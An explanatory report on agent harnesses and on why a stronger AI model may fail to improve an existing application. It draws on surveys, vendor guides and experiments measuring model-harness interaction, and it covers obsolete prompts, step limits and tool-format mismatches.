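# Why a new AI model may not improve an existing application, and how engineers find the cause

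## What is a harness, and when is an application bound by it?

An AI model is a trained network that takes in text or images and returns output. Companies usually build an application around the model for their staff or customers, such as a support desk or an assistant that repairs code. Much of that application is ordinary software that gives the model instructions, connects it to the company's data, provides tools, and limits what the system may do. Engineers call this software the harness. AI companies release stronger models every few months, and replacing the old model in a working application can be as simple as changing one name in a settings file. Sometimes the company's own tests then show little change. The new model may be no better at that work, the harness may keep the application from benefiting, or the tests may be unable to detect the improvement.

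### One turn of the loop

A model by itself answers one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can request a tool but needs other software to run it, as Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, explains in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). An agent is a model together with the software that repeatedly carries out its requests and returns the results to it until the job ends.

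For example, a developer might tell their company's in-house coding assistant that invoices show the wrong total whenever the customer has a discount. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will receive: the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool, the rules about which folders may change, and the developer's message. It sends this to the model, which returns a request to search the code for the word "discount". The request is only text that names a tool and a search term. The harness checks it against its permissions, runs the search, adds the result to the context and sends the whole context back to the model. The model then returns a request to open one of the files, then one to edit it, and each time the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the context. The loop ends when the model returns a message without a tool request,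 or when the run reaches a limit on steps, time or money.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a real product that works in much the same way: Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line. Before the user's message, Codex inserts a description of the sandbox (the restricted area in which its commands run), the rules for asking the user's permission, and a note of the current folder. Its tools include a shell for running commands, a plan that the model can update, web search, and any tools the user has added. In Bolin's example, the model requests the contents of a README file, Codex runs the command, and both the request and the file's text go into the next prompt. One turn, which runs from the user's message to the final reply, may contain hundreds of tool calls. These can fill the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call.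 When the conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents it, which is called compaction.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, formally defines a harness *h* as three procedures, (*C*, *U*, *T*). *C* builds the context from the current state of the run, and the model *m* returns an action given that context. *U* executes the action, collects the result and updates the state. The cycle repeats until *T*, the stopping rule, ends it. An agent is the pair (*m*, *h*), so its score measures the two together. Developers measure such systems with evals, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise states that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

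### The parts of a harness

Three procedures are enough to define a harness, but an engineer looking for a fault needs a finer division. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, divides the harness into six parts. The right-hand column shows what each part might contain in the coding assistant.

| Part | What it does | In the coding assistant |
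|---|---|---|
| Observation interface | Turns raw signals into something the model can use | Cuts a long error log down to the lines around the error |
| Context manager | Selects what goes into each call to the model | Picks the instructions, the relevant files and a summary of earlier steps |
| Control loop | Orders the steps, repeats failed ones, stops the run | Retries a failed search twice and ends the run after 50 steps |
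| Action interface | Maps the model's requests to real operations | Searches, opens and edits files |
| State store | Keeps history, plans and products | Holds the list of changed files and the notes from yesterday's session |
| Verification and governance | Checks and restricts what happens | Blocks edits to the payment folder and asks before deleting anything |

Every row contains decisions that were quite possibly made with an older model in mind. For example, a limit of fifty steps may have been generous for a model that drifted off task after twenty.

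*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) lists four parts that a harness must have: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of the context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model following instructions. The paper supports each requirement by considering what happens without it. Without the loop, the system answers once and stops. Without tools, it cannot read or change anything outside its own text. Without context management, results pile up and the useful ones get lost. Without control, nobody can tell whether the agent did what it reported. A sentence in the prompt asking the assistant to leave the payment folder alone would not meet the control requirement, but a file permission that makes the edit impossible would. Long-term memory, several cooperating agents and a user interface are optional under this definition.

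People use the word much more loosely than that. Katelyn Lesse, one of the two leaders of Anthropic's developer platform, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Anthropic's Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang* that it can mean many different things, including "literally just a loop" or the loop plus all the tools packaged with it. Some writers separate the harness, which runs the loop, from the scaffold, which is the instructions, tool descriptions and formats that the model works from. Hugging Face makes this distinction but adds that neither word has a universally accepted definition. Anthropic treats the two as synonyms. An *evaluation harness* is different software that runs an agent through a set of test tasks and records the grades.

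When considering upgrades, it is useful to define the harness in the broadest sense, as everything around the model that turns it into a working system. An engineer who swaps the model leaves all of that in place, and any part of it might limit the results. A definition that covered only the loop would leave out the tool descriptions and permissions, which may well be the cause.

### What "harness-bound" means

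Ordinary programs can be bound in a similar way. Suppose a program spends 90 seconds waiting for data from a slow disk and 10 seconds calculating. A processor twice as fast would only cut the total from 100 seconds to 95. The same processor would noticeably speed up a program that spends most of its time calculating, but this one is disk-bound, so only a faster disk or fewer reads from it will help much.

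An application is harness-bound when its harness limits its results, so that a stronger model adds little until the harness changes. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, but researchers are actively studying the question behind it. Guo and colleagues organise their survey around whether the model, the harness, or the coupling between them limits an agent's performance.

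The comparison with a disk is weaker for that third possibility, because a disk is about as slow for one processor as for another, while a harness can suit one model and hamper the next. The central claim of *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of models and harnesses across several kinds of task, is that a harness's value depends on both the model and the task. In that study, the GPT model does well in a sparse harness called PI, partly because it sets explicit time limits on most of its own shell commands. Kimi, a Chinese model, makes more errors in handling commands and benefits from a harness that catches them. An application is therefore harness-bound only with respect to certain models and a certain mix of tasks.

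### An invented example

In this invented example, the company tests its coding assistant on 100 repair tasks. Sixty require only the tools the harness already provides, for searching, opening and editing files. The other 40 also require a test runner, a tool that executes the project's automated tests and lists the failures. The harness doesn't include one, perhaps because someone worried two years ago about letting a model execute code. The old model solves 57 of the first 60 tasks, and the new model solves 58. Neither solves any of the other 40.

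The company's engineers then add the test runner and run both models again. The old model now also solves 10 of the 40 harder tasks, for a total of 67, and the new model solves 30, for a total of 88.

| | Old model | New model | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First harness, no test runner | 57 | 58 | 1 |
| Second harness, with test runner | 67 | 88 | 21 |
| Gain from the test runner | 10 | 30 | **20** |

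The upgrade is worth 1 point in the first harness and 21 in the second. The difference between those two gains is the model-harness interaction, the extent to which the benefit of a better model depends on the harness it runs in:

interaction = (88 − 67) − (58 − 57) = 21 − 1 = 20 points

The test runner adds 30 points to the new model's score and 10 to the old model's, so subtracting down the columns also gives 30 − 10 = 20. If the interaction were zero, the upgrade would add the same number of points in either harness, and the company could evaluate the new model in whichever one it had.

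With more than two models or harnesses a single subtraction no longer covers the table, and researchers use a more general form. Wang and colleagues compute, for every pair of model and harness, the score one would expect if the two simply added up, and take the interaction as what remains:

interaction for a pair = its score − (overall mean + model effect + harness effect)

The model effect is the amount by which a model's average over all harnesses exceeds the overall mean, and the harness effect is the amount by which a harness's average over all models exceeds it. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a comparison of seven harnesses on several hundred tasks, uses the same residual. In the invented table, the overall mean is 67.5. The new model averages 73, an effect of 5.5, and the second harness averages 77.5, an effect of 10. Adding both effects to the overall mean predicts 83 for the new model in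 the second harness. The actual score is 88, so the residual is +5. The residual is also +5 for the old model in the first harness, and −5 for the other two cells. A residual of 5 and an interaction of 20 describe the same table, because subtracting one gain from the other adds up the sizes of all four residuals. Anyone comparing published figures has to check which of the two a study reports.

The application in the example is harness-bound because no model could score above 60 in the first harness and the old model had already reached 57. If the old model had solved only 30 tasks, a better one could have gained up to 30 points without any change to the harness, and the missing test runner would have gone unnoticed for another generation or two. A missing tool makes an application harness-bound only once the model scores close to the maximum the harness allows. In practice, 60 would not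 be a strict limit, because real models sometimes work around a missing tool, for instance by reading the tests and reasoning about whether the repair would pass them. A one-point gain on 100 tasks could also easily be rerun noise, the change in score that appears when the same model and harness run the same tasks again.

### Capability overhang and elicitation

In the first harness the new model scores 58, although with one more tool it would score 88. A gap of this kind, between what a model can do and what the applications built on it achieve, goes by the name of capability overhang. The upgrade that seemed worthless in fact widened the overhang from 10 points to 30. (Both figures are minimums, as a third harness might do better still.)

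The term "capability overhang" often has a wider meaning. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries capture from them. A companion report, *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), describes it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. The report estimates this gap by counting reasoning tokens, the units of text that a model produces while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same ChatGPT plan, the user at the 95th percentile consumed seven times as many as the median user. Everyone in the comparison had the same product, so this difference measures people's habits and cannot show how much any harness holds back. McAteer's *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (2026), an essay by a software engineer, uses the term in a sense closer to the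 engineering one. It plots model and harness as two curves, with an overhang wherever the model's curve is ahead. McAteer dates the first signs of an overhang in coding tools to the end of 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1.

Measuring an overhang requires elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do by adjusting prompts, tools, budgets and settings, and setting aside the application's existing harness if necessary. Adding the test runner to the coding assistant was a small example. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses elicitation to avoid underestimating dangerous abilities. Its paper *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes techniques that include prompting the model to break a task down, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, and placing the model inside an agent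 scaffold. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

Elicitation involves deciding which failures to attribute to the model. Guidelines from METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, separate "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if a modest fix removes it and the fix would work on nearly any set of tasks. For example, agent code might accidentally cut off the end of the task instructions. Real failures have no obvious remedy, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR described its categories as informed guesses that it had not yet tested by experiment, so they are best used as an aid for sorting failures.

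### Four places where the limit can lie

Before anyone at the company thought of the test runner, the engineers had only two numbers, 57 and 58. At least four situations could have produced them.

The limit may lie in the **harness**, as it did in the example.

The problem may be in the **test**. Suppose the new model had repaired 88 programs, but the scoring rule accepted only edits identical to a stored solution and so rejected 30 correct repairs. Anthropic lists grading bugs, harness constraints and ambiguous tasks among the reasons a capable agent scores low. A saturated eval also leaves little room to show improvement, because current models already score near the maximum.

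The **task** itself may leave no room for improvement. If 40 of the bug reports omit a fact needed for the repair, a better model will fail on them as the old one did, and so would a human developer given only those reports. Some work is easy enough that the old model already did it as well as anyone needs.

Finally, the **model** may be the limit, because the new one is no better at this sort of repair, even if it has improved at other tasks. This is the hardest of the four to establish. METR acknowledges that even its "real" failures may come from scaffolding that is too simple, and that the ideal tool would take a lot of work to identify or build. An engineer can therefore conclude only that the model has failed in every harness tried so far.

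## How often does a new model fail to improve a working application?

No one seems to have published a count of upgrades that failed to improve an application. The closest evidence is an October 2026 survey by VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. VentureBeat asked whether, in the previous year, their company had changed the model in a production AI system (one that customers or employees already depend on) without changing the rest of the application. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports that 47% said yes. The table shows how those respondents said the swap went.

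| Subject | Answer | Share of those who had swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering work beyond changing the model | Almost none, close to a configuration change | 13% |
| | A few weeks or more | 70% |
| | More than a month (included in the 70%) | 36% |
| Result | The new model did as well as the old one or better | 55% |
| | Performance dropped and the company reworked the application, or it went back to the old model | 45% |

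Since 45% of 47% is about 21%, roughly one respondent in five works at a company where a swap went badly at first.

### How firm the figures are

Marshall gives these results as percentages without saying how many people responded, but an earlier round of the same survey, in June 2026, had 101 respondents, according to VentureBeat's *Where enterprise AI agent governance hasn't caught up*. Those respondents had chosen to take part, and VentureBeat advises reading some of its findings only as signs of a direction.

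If the October round was about as large, some 47 people had a swap to describe, and 21 of them made up the 45%. With so few answers, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the true share could be from 31% to 59%. Marshall adds that the 45% has not changed statistically significantly since September. That is weak evidence of a stable rate, because with two samples of this size, a change would have had to be about 20 points to be significant.

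Some rounds have been far smaller. In a separate VentureBeat survey about which AI suppliers companies use, Anthropic's share rose from 28.6% in February 2026 to 56.2% in March. The March figure represents nine of 16 respondents, and VentureBeat marked it as "directional only". The October survey is good enough to show that troublesome swaps are common among companies like these, but not whether they are a third of all swaps or more than half.

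### What "as well or better" covers

The 55% also combines very different results, a problem that a larger sample would not fix. Companies gave the same answer whether their application improved a great deal, gained 1% on an old eval (as some customers of AI suppliers have reported), or did not change at all. Since 45% of swaps went badly at first and an unknown share of the rest may have brought no gain, the share without an immediate improvement could be anywhere from 45% to close to 100%.

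Not every company in the survey wanted a better result, either. VentureBeat did not ask why companies had changed models or whether the new one was cheaper, and Marshall names lower prices as one reason to switch. A company that moves to a cheaper model has fully succeeded if it works "as well as the old one". If performance drops, the cheaper model may simply be weaker, in which case the drop is not evidence of what happens when a company adopts a stronger model. Some other companies have to switch because suppliers eventually shut off old models.

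The wording also leaves out teams that tried a new model on their own tests, saw no benefit and kept the old one. These teams hadn't replaced anything, so they would have answered no to the first question, but including them would raise the failure rate. The survey therefore counts some swaps that were never meant as improvements and misses some attempted improvements that failed, and the published percentages don't show which error is larger.

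### Where the weeks of work go

Respondents were not asked which parts of their applications they had reworked. The length of the work is also a poor guide to how badly a swap went, because careful testing takes time even when it finds nothing wrong. Since 70% of respondents needed a few weeks or more and 55% ended up with a model that did as well or better, at least 25% must be in both groups.

GitLab's *Model Migration Process* describes how the company, which makes tools for software developers, switches its features to new models. The team responsible for each feature evaluates the new model, then releases the new version behind a feature flag, a switch that can turn the version on for some users and off again if it causes problems. The team watches performance, makes adjustments, and removes the flag once the migration is complete. When a supplier plans to discontinue a model, GitLab's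 staff aim to finish at least two to four weeks before the cutoff. A company that works like this would probably report weeks of engineering even for a swap that went well.

Other companies do run into trouble, and Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, explained why to VentureBeat. Box stores and manages documents for businesses, and its AI features answer questions about them. Kus said that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with. When they later change the model, it "just maybe acts differently", and the application can get worse. He said newer models often don't bring better results, though executives often assume they will. He expects the most severe differences to come from changing the harness, and smaller ones from switching between leading models, because those models are all very good. Box now tests combinations of harnesses and models to find out which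 work.

This account describes how an application becomes harness-bound, and it comes from someone who has to deal with the problem. But it is one executive's general impression, given in a podcast interview without figures, so "often" could mean a fifth of the time or most of it.

Ren Zhang, PayPal's global head of AI product, said the company has had to change the model in an application "many times". For an agent that helps shoppers find and buy products, PayPal moved to a smaller, faster model and fine-tuned it, training it further on the company's own examples. Marshall reports that in internal testing, before the agent reached any customers, accuracy improved but not enough. PayPal later decided to fine-tune less, partly because fine-tuning takes a specialist team and partly because it must be redone for each new model.

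If a company has fine-tuned its old model for a particular job, a new model without that training may do no better at the job, even if it is much stronger in general. An engineer who saw only the two scores could easily blame the harness, but the cause is the fine-tuning, which changed the old model itself.

Experiences like these make some engineers reluctant to try a new model. Sudhanshu Bist, who runs platform infrastructure at Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work, would happily let a small model finish a coding challenge that a larger one had started, but would "probably stick to the existing model" in a production system.

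### How quickly companies change models

If many companies share that caution, old models should stay in use long after better ones appear. Datadog sells software that monitors its customers' applications and records which models they call. Its *State of AI Engineering* draws on data from more than a thousand customers and finds that they add new models quickly and drop old ones slowly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 17% of these customers in its first month, but in March 2026, 19% were still using its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, and 22% were using GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024. GPT-4o was still the most common model in that month's requests, although OpenAI had already retired it from ChatGPT.

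Vercel's figures, by contrast, show customers moving to new models quickly. Vercel sells a gateway, software that passes an application's requests to whichever supplier's model the customer chooses. According to its *AI Gateway production index*, which covers more than 200,000 teams up to April 2026, Sonnet 4.6 took over most of the Sonnet family's traffic within its first full month. Vercel describes the migration as "a config change". The July *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports faster cases. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, carried 76% of its family's June traffic after barely two weeks on the market. Within four days, Claude Fable 5 was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to the established Opus 4.8. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports Vercel data that put the half-life of a model at six weeks, with most traffic on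 models less than two months old.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two companies measure different things. Datadog counts the organisations that use a model at all, while Vercel's figures for Sonnet and GLM are shares of the text passing through its gateway. If a company builds a busy new coding agent on the latest model and leaves a small invoice reader on GPT-4o, Datadog would still count it as a GPT-4o user, but nearly all its traffic in Vercel's data would be on the new model. Such mixtures must be common, since more than 70% of the organisations in Datadog's data use three or more models. The two companies also have different customers. Vercel's gateway customers have chosen a product meant to make switching models easy, and Vercel has an interest in saying that switching is easy. Datadog warns that its customers are an imperfect sample of the market and lean towards companies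 that take software infrastructure seriously.

Neither set of figures measures whether the applications improved. Traffic can move to a new model because new applications start on it or because engineers want to try it. GLM 5.2's customer numbers grew far faster than its traffic in the first two weeks, which suggests many small trials. An old model can stay in place because its replacement failed a test, or because the application works and nobody has looked at it for a year.

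Vercel describes a model swap as a configuration change, but only 13% of respondents to VentureBeat's survey had found it that easy. Most likely, Vercel means the switch itself, while the respondents were also counting the work that followed. A gateway can send the next request to a different model within seconds, but the company still has to find out whether its application works as well with that model and fix whatever doesn't. If the six-week half-life is roughly right for these companies, the 36% that needed more than a month may have finished just as the next candidate model appeared.

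### Upgrades that helped at once

Some companies have seen a new model do better almost immediately. The best-documented cases come from February 2026, when Anthropic gave a few customers access to Claude Opus 4.6 days before its release. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, ran the model on BigLaw Bench, its own benchmark of legal work. According to Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026), Opus 4.6 scored 90.2%, the first Anthropic model to pass 90%, and got full marks on 40% of the tasks. Harvey also had experienced lawyers try the model, and one found its output "smart and analytical".

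The size of Harvey's gain is unclear because Anthropic gives no score for the previous model. Opus 4.6 would be the first to pass 90% whether the earlier model scored 89% or 75%. Anthropic also does not describe the benchmark's harness, so the result may not carry over to the product Harvey's customers use.

Box gave a clearer before-and-after figure. At the launch, the technology news site ITPro quoted Yashodha Bhavnani, Box's head of AI, as saying that the score on the company's own eval rose from a baseline of 58% to 68%. Bhavnani called this a 10% lift, but it is a rise of ten percentage points, or about a sixth over the baseline. Kus, Box's chief technology officer, later warned that newer models often bring no improvement. The two statements are compatible because Bhavnani's figure was for one model and Kus was speaking about new models in general. An average can also rise by ten points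 while some of the applications behind it get worse.

The other early reports concern single tasks. At bolt.new, whose product builds web applications from written instructions, the previous model had failed to fix a developer's faulty chart in more than five attempts. Opus 4.6 found the cause on its first try: the program was sending eight searches to a customer database at once, and other queries were bypassing the limit on how many it could send. At Shopify, which provides software for online shops, Ben Lafferty had the model translate a large code library from one programming language to another. It translated almost all the tests in one go and checked its work against the originals.

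All of these reports reached the public through the model's maker or as part of its launch. Anthropic chose which customers to feature in its article and acknowledges that "not all of the feedback was glowing", but includes no specific complaints. The testers also sought out their hardest problems, which the old model had already failed to solve. This favours any new model, because if the old one has failed to fix a bug five times, the new one can only do as badly or better. No tester reports trying the old model again on these problems.

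Even so, the bolt.new and Shopify cases are hard to dismiss as publicity, because they include details of what the model did. Those details also suggest why these upgrades helped immediately. The model could already read the code it needed, and in Shopify's case it had tests to run, so the old model was probably limited by its reasoning rather than its tools. Alexandre Pesant, an engineering lead at Lovable, another company whose product builds applications, noticed that the model worked more autonomously now that it could use a browser and test its own work inside Lovable. Pesant also got further than before on a personal project involving subway maps and routes, after turning the model's reasoning effort up to the maximum. A company that changed only the model's name in its settings file might have had neither the browser nor the higher effort setting.

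## How can a harness hide what a new model can do?

The browser and the effort setting that helped Pesant are both part of the harness. A harness can limit a new model's performance in at least six ways, and several of them may affect the same application at once.

### Missing information, tools or permissions

A harness determines what the model can see and do. Suppose a shop's support assistant can read the returns policy but not the order records, and a customer asks whether it is too late to send a jacket back. The answer depends on the delivery date, which the model can't work out by reasoning. A stronger model may explain the policy more clearly or ask the customer for the date, but it can answer without asking only if the date appears somewhere else it can read, such as in an email the customer has pasted into the chat.

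In March 2026, a bug in Anthropic's own software got past Code Review, a tool in which a Claude model examines proposed changes to code. The bug involved several systems whose code was spread across more than one repository (a store of one project's files). *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that Anthropic later reran Code Review on the faulty change. Given the relevant repositories, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, while the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic doesn't report whether Opus 4.7 also finds the bug without them, but the company is now adding support for extra repositories, which suggests that they were needed. A single bug can't show how often missing context hides the difference between two models.

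Permissions can hide a model's ability just as a missing tool can. An agent that must wait for a person to approve every command will be idle for much of the day, however capable its model is. Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of Vercel, said at an Anthropic conference in San Francisco that his company was "now engineering more around tool approvals". InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026) also reports that two Anthropic employees called infrastructure, rather than intelligence, the bottleneck for agents in production. Their view may be biased, because they were demonstrating a product that supplies such infrastructure.

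When the harness leaves out something essential, the old and new models tend to fail on the same tasks. The new model may even score lower. For example, if the old model guessed a missing delivery date and was sometimes right, a new model that asks for the date will lose marks on any test that expects an immediate answer.

### Instructions written for an older model

Teams often respond to a failure by adding a line to the prompt. In a talk at Anthropic's London conference in May 2026, transcribed in Sozai's *The capability curve*, the speaker said that a team eventually has a "Frankenstein prompt" of 3,000 lines, most of them written for previous models and for failures that may no longer happen. *Anthropic's Code with Claude showed off coding's future* (2026) identifies the speaker as the Anthropic engineer Jeremy Hadfield.

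Hadfield's example came from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat application. Its prompt included an example of how to write citations in a format that the application no longer used. Earlier models had largely ignored the example, so nobody noticed the mistake. While preparing to launch Claude 4, Anthropic found that the new model followed the example and produced citations in the wrong format. Changing a few characters in the prompt fixed these errors.

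The prompt had been wrong for some time, but the error didn't show because the older models didn't follow the prompt closely. A model that follows instructions better will make this sort of problem worse, because nothing in the prompt marks which instructions the company still wants followed. A very capable model might notice that two instructions conflict, but an obsolete instruction that conflicts with nothing looks the same as a current one.

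OpenAI warned of the same effect in its *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*. It had trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more literally than its earlier models, and it told developers to expect some prompt rewriting.

Some instructions that helped one model will make another stop early. Coding harnesses often ask for a preamble, a short message that tells the user what the agent is about to do. OpenAI (2025) warned that GPT-5-Codex, a model specialised for coding, doesn't support preambles and will stop before finishing the task if the prompt asks for them. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* extends the warning to upfront plans and status updates. The control loop may be part of the reason, since a harness that ends the run at the first message without a tool request would treat an announcement as the final answer. The user sees the agent describe a sensible plan and then stop without carrying it out.

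An obsolete instruction usually causes a cluster of similar errors that starts on the day of the upgrade. An overall score can hide these errors. If a new model correctly answers eight questions in a hundred that the old model got wrong, but an old instruction makes it fail seven that the old model got right, the overall score rises by only one point.

### Steps designed for a weaker planner

Some harnesses fix the order of the work in advance. For example, a program might split an 80-page contract into ten parts, have the model summarise each part, and then have it assess the risks from the ten summaries. This design was reasonable for a model that handled long documents poorly. But if a definition on page 5 changes the meaning of a clause on page 70, and the summary of the opening pages omits that definition, the model has to assess the risks without it and can't go back to look it up.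 A stronger model will write better summaries and may omit fewer such details, but the harness still doesn't let it read the contract as a whole.

Hadfield compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, to someone who starts assembling IKEA furniture and reads the instructions only after failing. Developers compensated by adding planning steps to their harnesses. They also split long jobs into small pieces, because models lost track of work that took hundreds of thousands of tokens. According to Hadfield, newer Claude models read and plan before they act without being forced to, and stay coherent up to about a million tokens, though not perfectly beyond that.

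At the San Francisco conference, Rauch said that smarter models had let Vercel simplify its harness. The models now write the intermediate code they need in a sandbox, where Vercel had previously relied on predefined helper agents (sub-agents), each with a fixed job. People from Harvey, Cognition (which makes AI products for programmers) and Gamma (which makes them for presenters) each described having to rewrite their product after a jump in the models' ability. All of them were customers speaking at a supplier's event, and InfoQ gives no measurements of how much the old designs had hurt performance.

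The experimental evidence is more mixed. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five open-source coding agents that all use the same model, GPT-4o, on 300 GitHub issues (reports of bugs and requests for features in public software projects). Only 52 issues were solved by all five agents. The best agent missed 37 issues that at least one other agent solved, and the other four each missed between 65 and 82. *ReCreate* concludes that hand-designed harnesses "cap performance". Some of the gap would appear even if the harnesses were identical, because an agent that attempts the same issues five times also solves some of them only once or twice. Results from GPT-4o are also weak evidence of whether a harness holds back a model that plans much better.

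A compulsory planning step can even help. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) had two open models write a plan before repairing code, in two harnesses each. Scores rose in all four combinations, by 1.8 to 2.4 percentage points, which is only about ten more repairs per combination on a test of 500 issues. Both models had about 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a trained network), far fewer than the leading commercial models. A stronger model may not need the planning step, but the step does harm only if the plan it imposes is worse than what the model would have done by itself.

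This fault is hard to notice from outside because every stage still finishes and the new model's text reads a little better at each one, even though the final result hardly changes.

### Limits on effort, turns and context

Harnesses also limit how much a model can think, how many steps it can take and how much text it can keep in context. Anthropic writes that, in general, a model's output improves the longer it thinks. The harness sets the reasoning effort with each call, and the model cannot raise it. If a team chose a low setting to get fast answers from its old model, that setting may cut the new model's thinking short on the difficult tasks where it would have done better. A stronger model can partly compensate by reaching the same answer with less thinking. For software engineering and business agents, Hadfield recommended the highest effort setting or one close to it, which uses more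 tokens.

In an experiment in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026), a model scored far lower in a harness that combined such restrictions. The task was to write a missing piece of code in Django, a widely used framework for building websites. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 64.1 without an agent harness. It scored 8.6 inside SWE-agent, a harness that in this experiment gave it the file's path but not its contents, and allowed ten steps. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the step limit, the missing file contents or the model's inexperience with the tools. The step limit and the missing contents probably made each other worse, because every step spent finding and reading the file left one fewer for writing and checking the code.

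A harness's context limit can stop a model from working at all. Claude Code has a fixed ceiling on context length, and two of the models that Thangarajah and colleagues tested were trained at a context length that conflicted with it. Requests to those models failed in Claude Code until the researchers adjusted the context length, although the same models worked in another harness. An engineer would notice that failure at once, but could more easily miss a harness that compacts the conversation at a length chosen for an older model. The new model then receives a summary when it could have used the full conversation, and if the summary omits an early requirement, the model will appear to have forgotten it.

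When a step limit is too low, many runs end after exactly the same number of steps, with work that is unfinished rather than wrong. A new model may reach the limit more often than its predecessor if it reads more files before editing and runs more checks afterwards.

### Tools unlike those the model trained with

A model may also have all the tools it needs and still use them badly, because it was trained with different ones. The software developer Armin Ronacher explains that a model learns from many training examples to write tool requests in a form the harness recognises. To edit a file, for example, it might supply the file's path, the text to replace and the replacement. If the request fails the harness's check, the harness returns an error and the model usually tries again.

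Harnesses differ in the tools they give a model. Claude Code's edit tool works by search and replace, while OpenAI's Codex uses apply_patch, for which the model describes the change as a patch in a set format (Willison, 2026). Developers train models on such tools through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training makes the choices behind successful attempts more likely. If all those attempts take place in one harness, the model also learns that harness's conventions. Some developers do this deliberately. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of coding models, explains that the harness used in reinforcement learning is the one customers receive, so any change to the product also changes the training.

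Cursor, which makes a code editor with a choice of models, gives each model its own instructions and tools because it has found that models may favour patterns close to those they saw in training. OpenAI calls switching to its own apply_patch tool "a major lever" for getting the most from its Codex models. It also measured a 2% increase in GPT-4.1's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues, when developers put tool descriptions in the dedicated field of the API (the interface through which software calls the model) instead of pasting them into the prompt.

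The effect can make a new model perform worse than an old one. Ronacher reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes misuse the edit tool in the sparse Pi harness, although older Claude models don't. He suspects that Anthropic trained the newer models on Claude Code's own edit tool, which is plausible, but only Anthropic could confirm it. A capable model recovers from most rejected edits by trying again, but each failed call stays in the context, where it uses up tokens and, Cursor warns, makes the model's later decisions worse.

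In *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness*, Breunig (2026) notes that AI companies train their own harness designs into their models, which makes the models work less well in other harnesses. Customers could once have corrected this by fine-tuning, but OpenAI has been winding down its fine-tuning service. Breunig expects leading models to come to resemble "appliances, not general platforms", reliable when used as the maker intended and hard to adapt to anything else. Some companies would find it easier to build applications this way, but they would depend on one supplier. Breunig also gives the opposing view, that strong general reasoning and coding ability will let models handle most other uses.

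Thangarajah and colleagues measured the coupling on open models, whose training is public. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified before and after training them on recorded runs from one harness, OpenHands. The table gives the percentage of issues the models solved in each of four harnesses and the gain from training, calculated from the paper's figures.

| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
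|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| After training (SWE-Lego) | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| **Gain** | **+23.6** | **+21.0** | **−10.0** | **+29.6** |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before training | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| After training (Nebius) | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| **Gain** | **+24.5** | **+19.2** | **+8.2** | **+6.4** |

The Nebius model fits Breunig's argument well because its gain shrinks from 24.5 points in the harness it trained with to 6.4 in mini-swe-agent. The SWE-Lego model fits less well, since it gains more in mini-swe-agent than in OpenHands. It falls below its untrained version only in OpenCode, where most of its tool requests are in a format that the harness can't read, so its score there mainly reflects the mismatch and hardly tests whether the model can repair code. Thangarajah and colleagues tested two more trained models,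 and training helped in 15 of the 16 combinations of trained model and harness. They conclude that training creates the differences between harnesses, because scores vary less among them before training. The scores do vary less in percentage points, but the untrained Qwen3-32B already falls from 29.0% to 8.0% when the harness changes, so some of the sensitivity existed before training.

In other experiments too, a gain more often shrinks than disappears. In *SKT* (2026), a model trained on runs from one harness and tested in another improved 49% to 58% as much as it would have if trained on runs from the test harness. Cases where training does real damage outside its own harness seem to involve small models or imitation, in which a model learns to reproduce recorded successful runs. In the Django experiment, training on SWE-agent runs raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 0 to 24.5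 inside SWE-agent but lowered its score without the harness from 52.9 to 5.9. The 32-billion-parameter version improved from 8.6 to 39.6 inside SWE-agent and lost nothing outside it.

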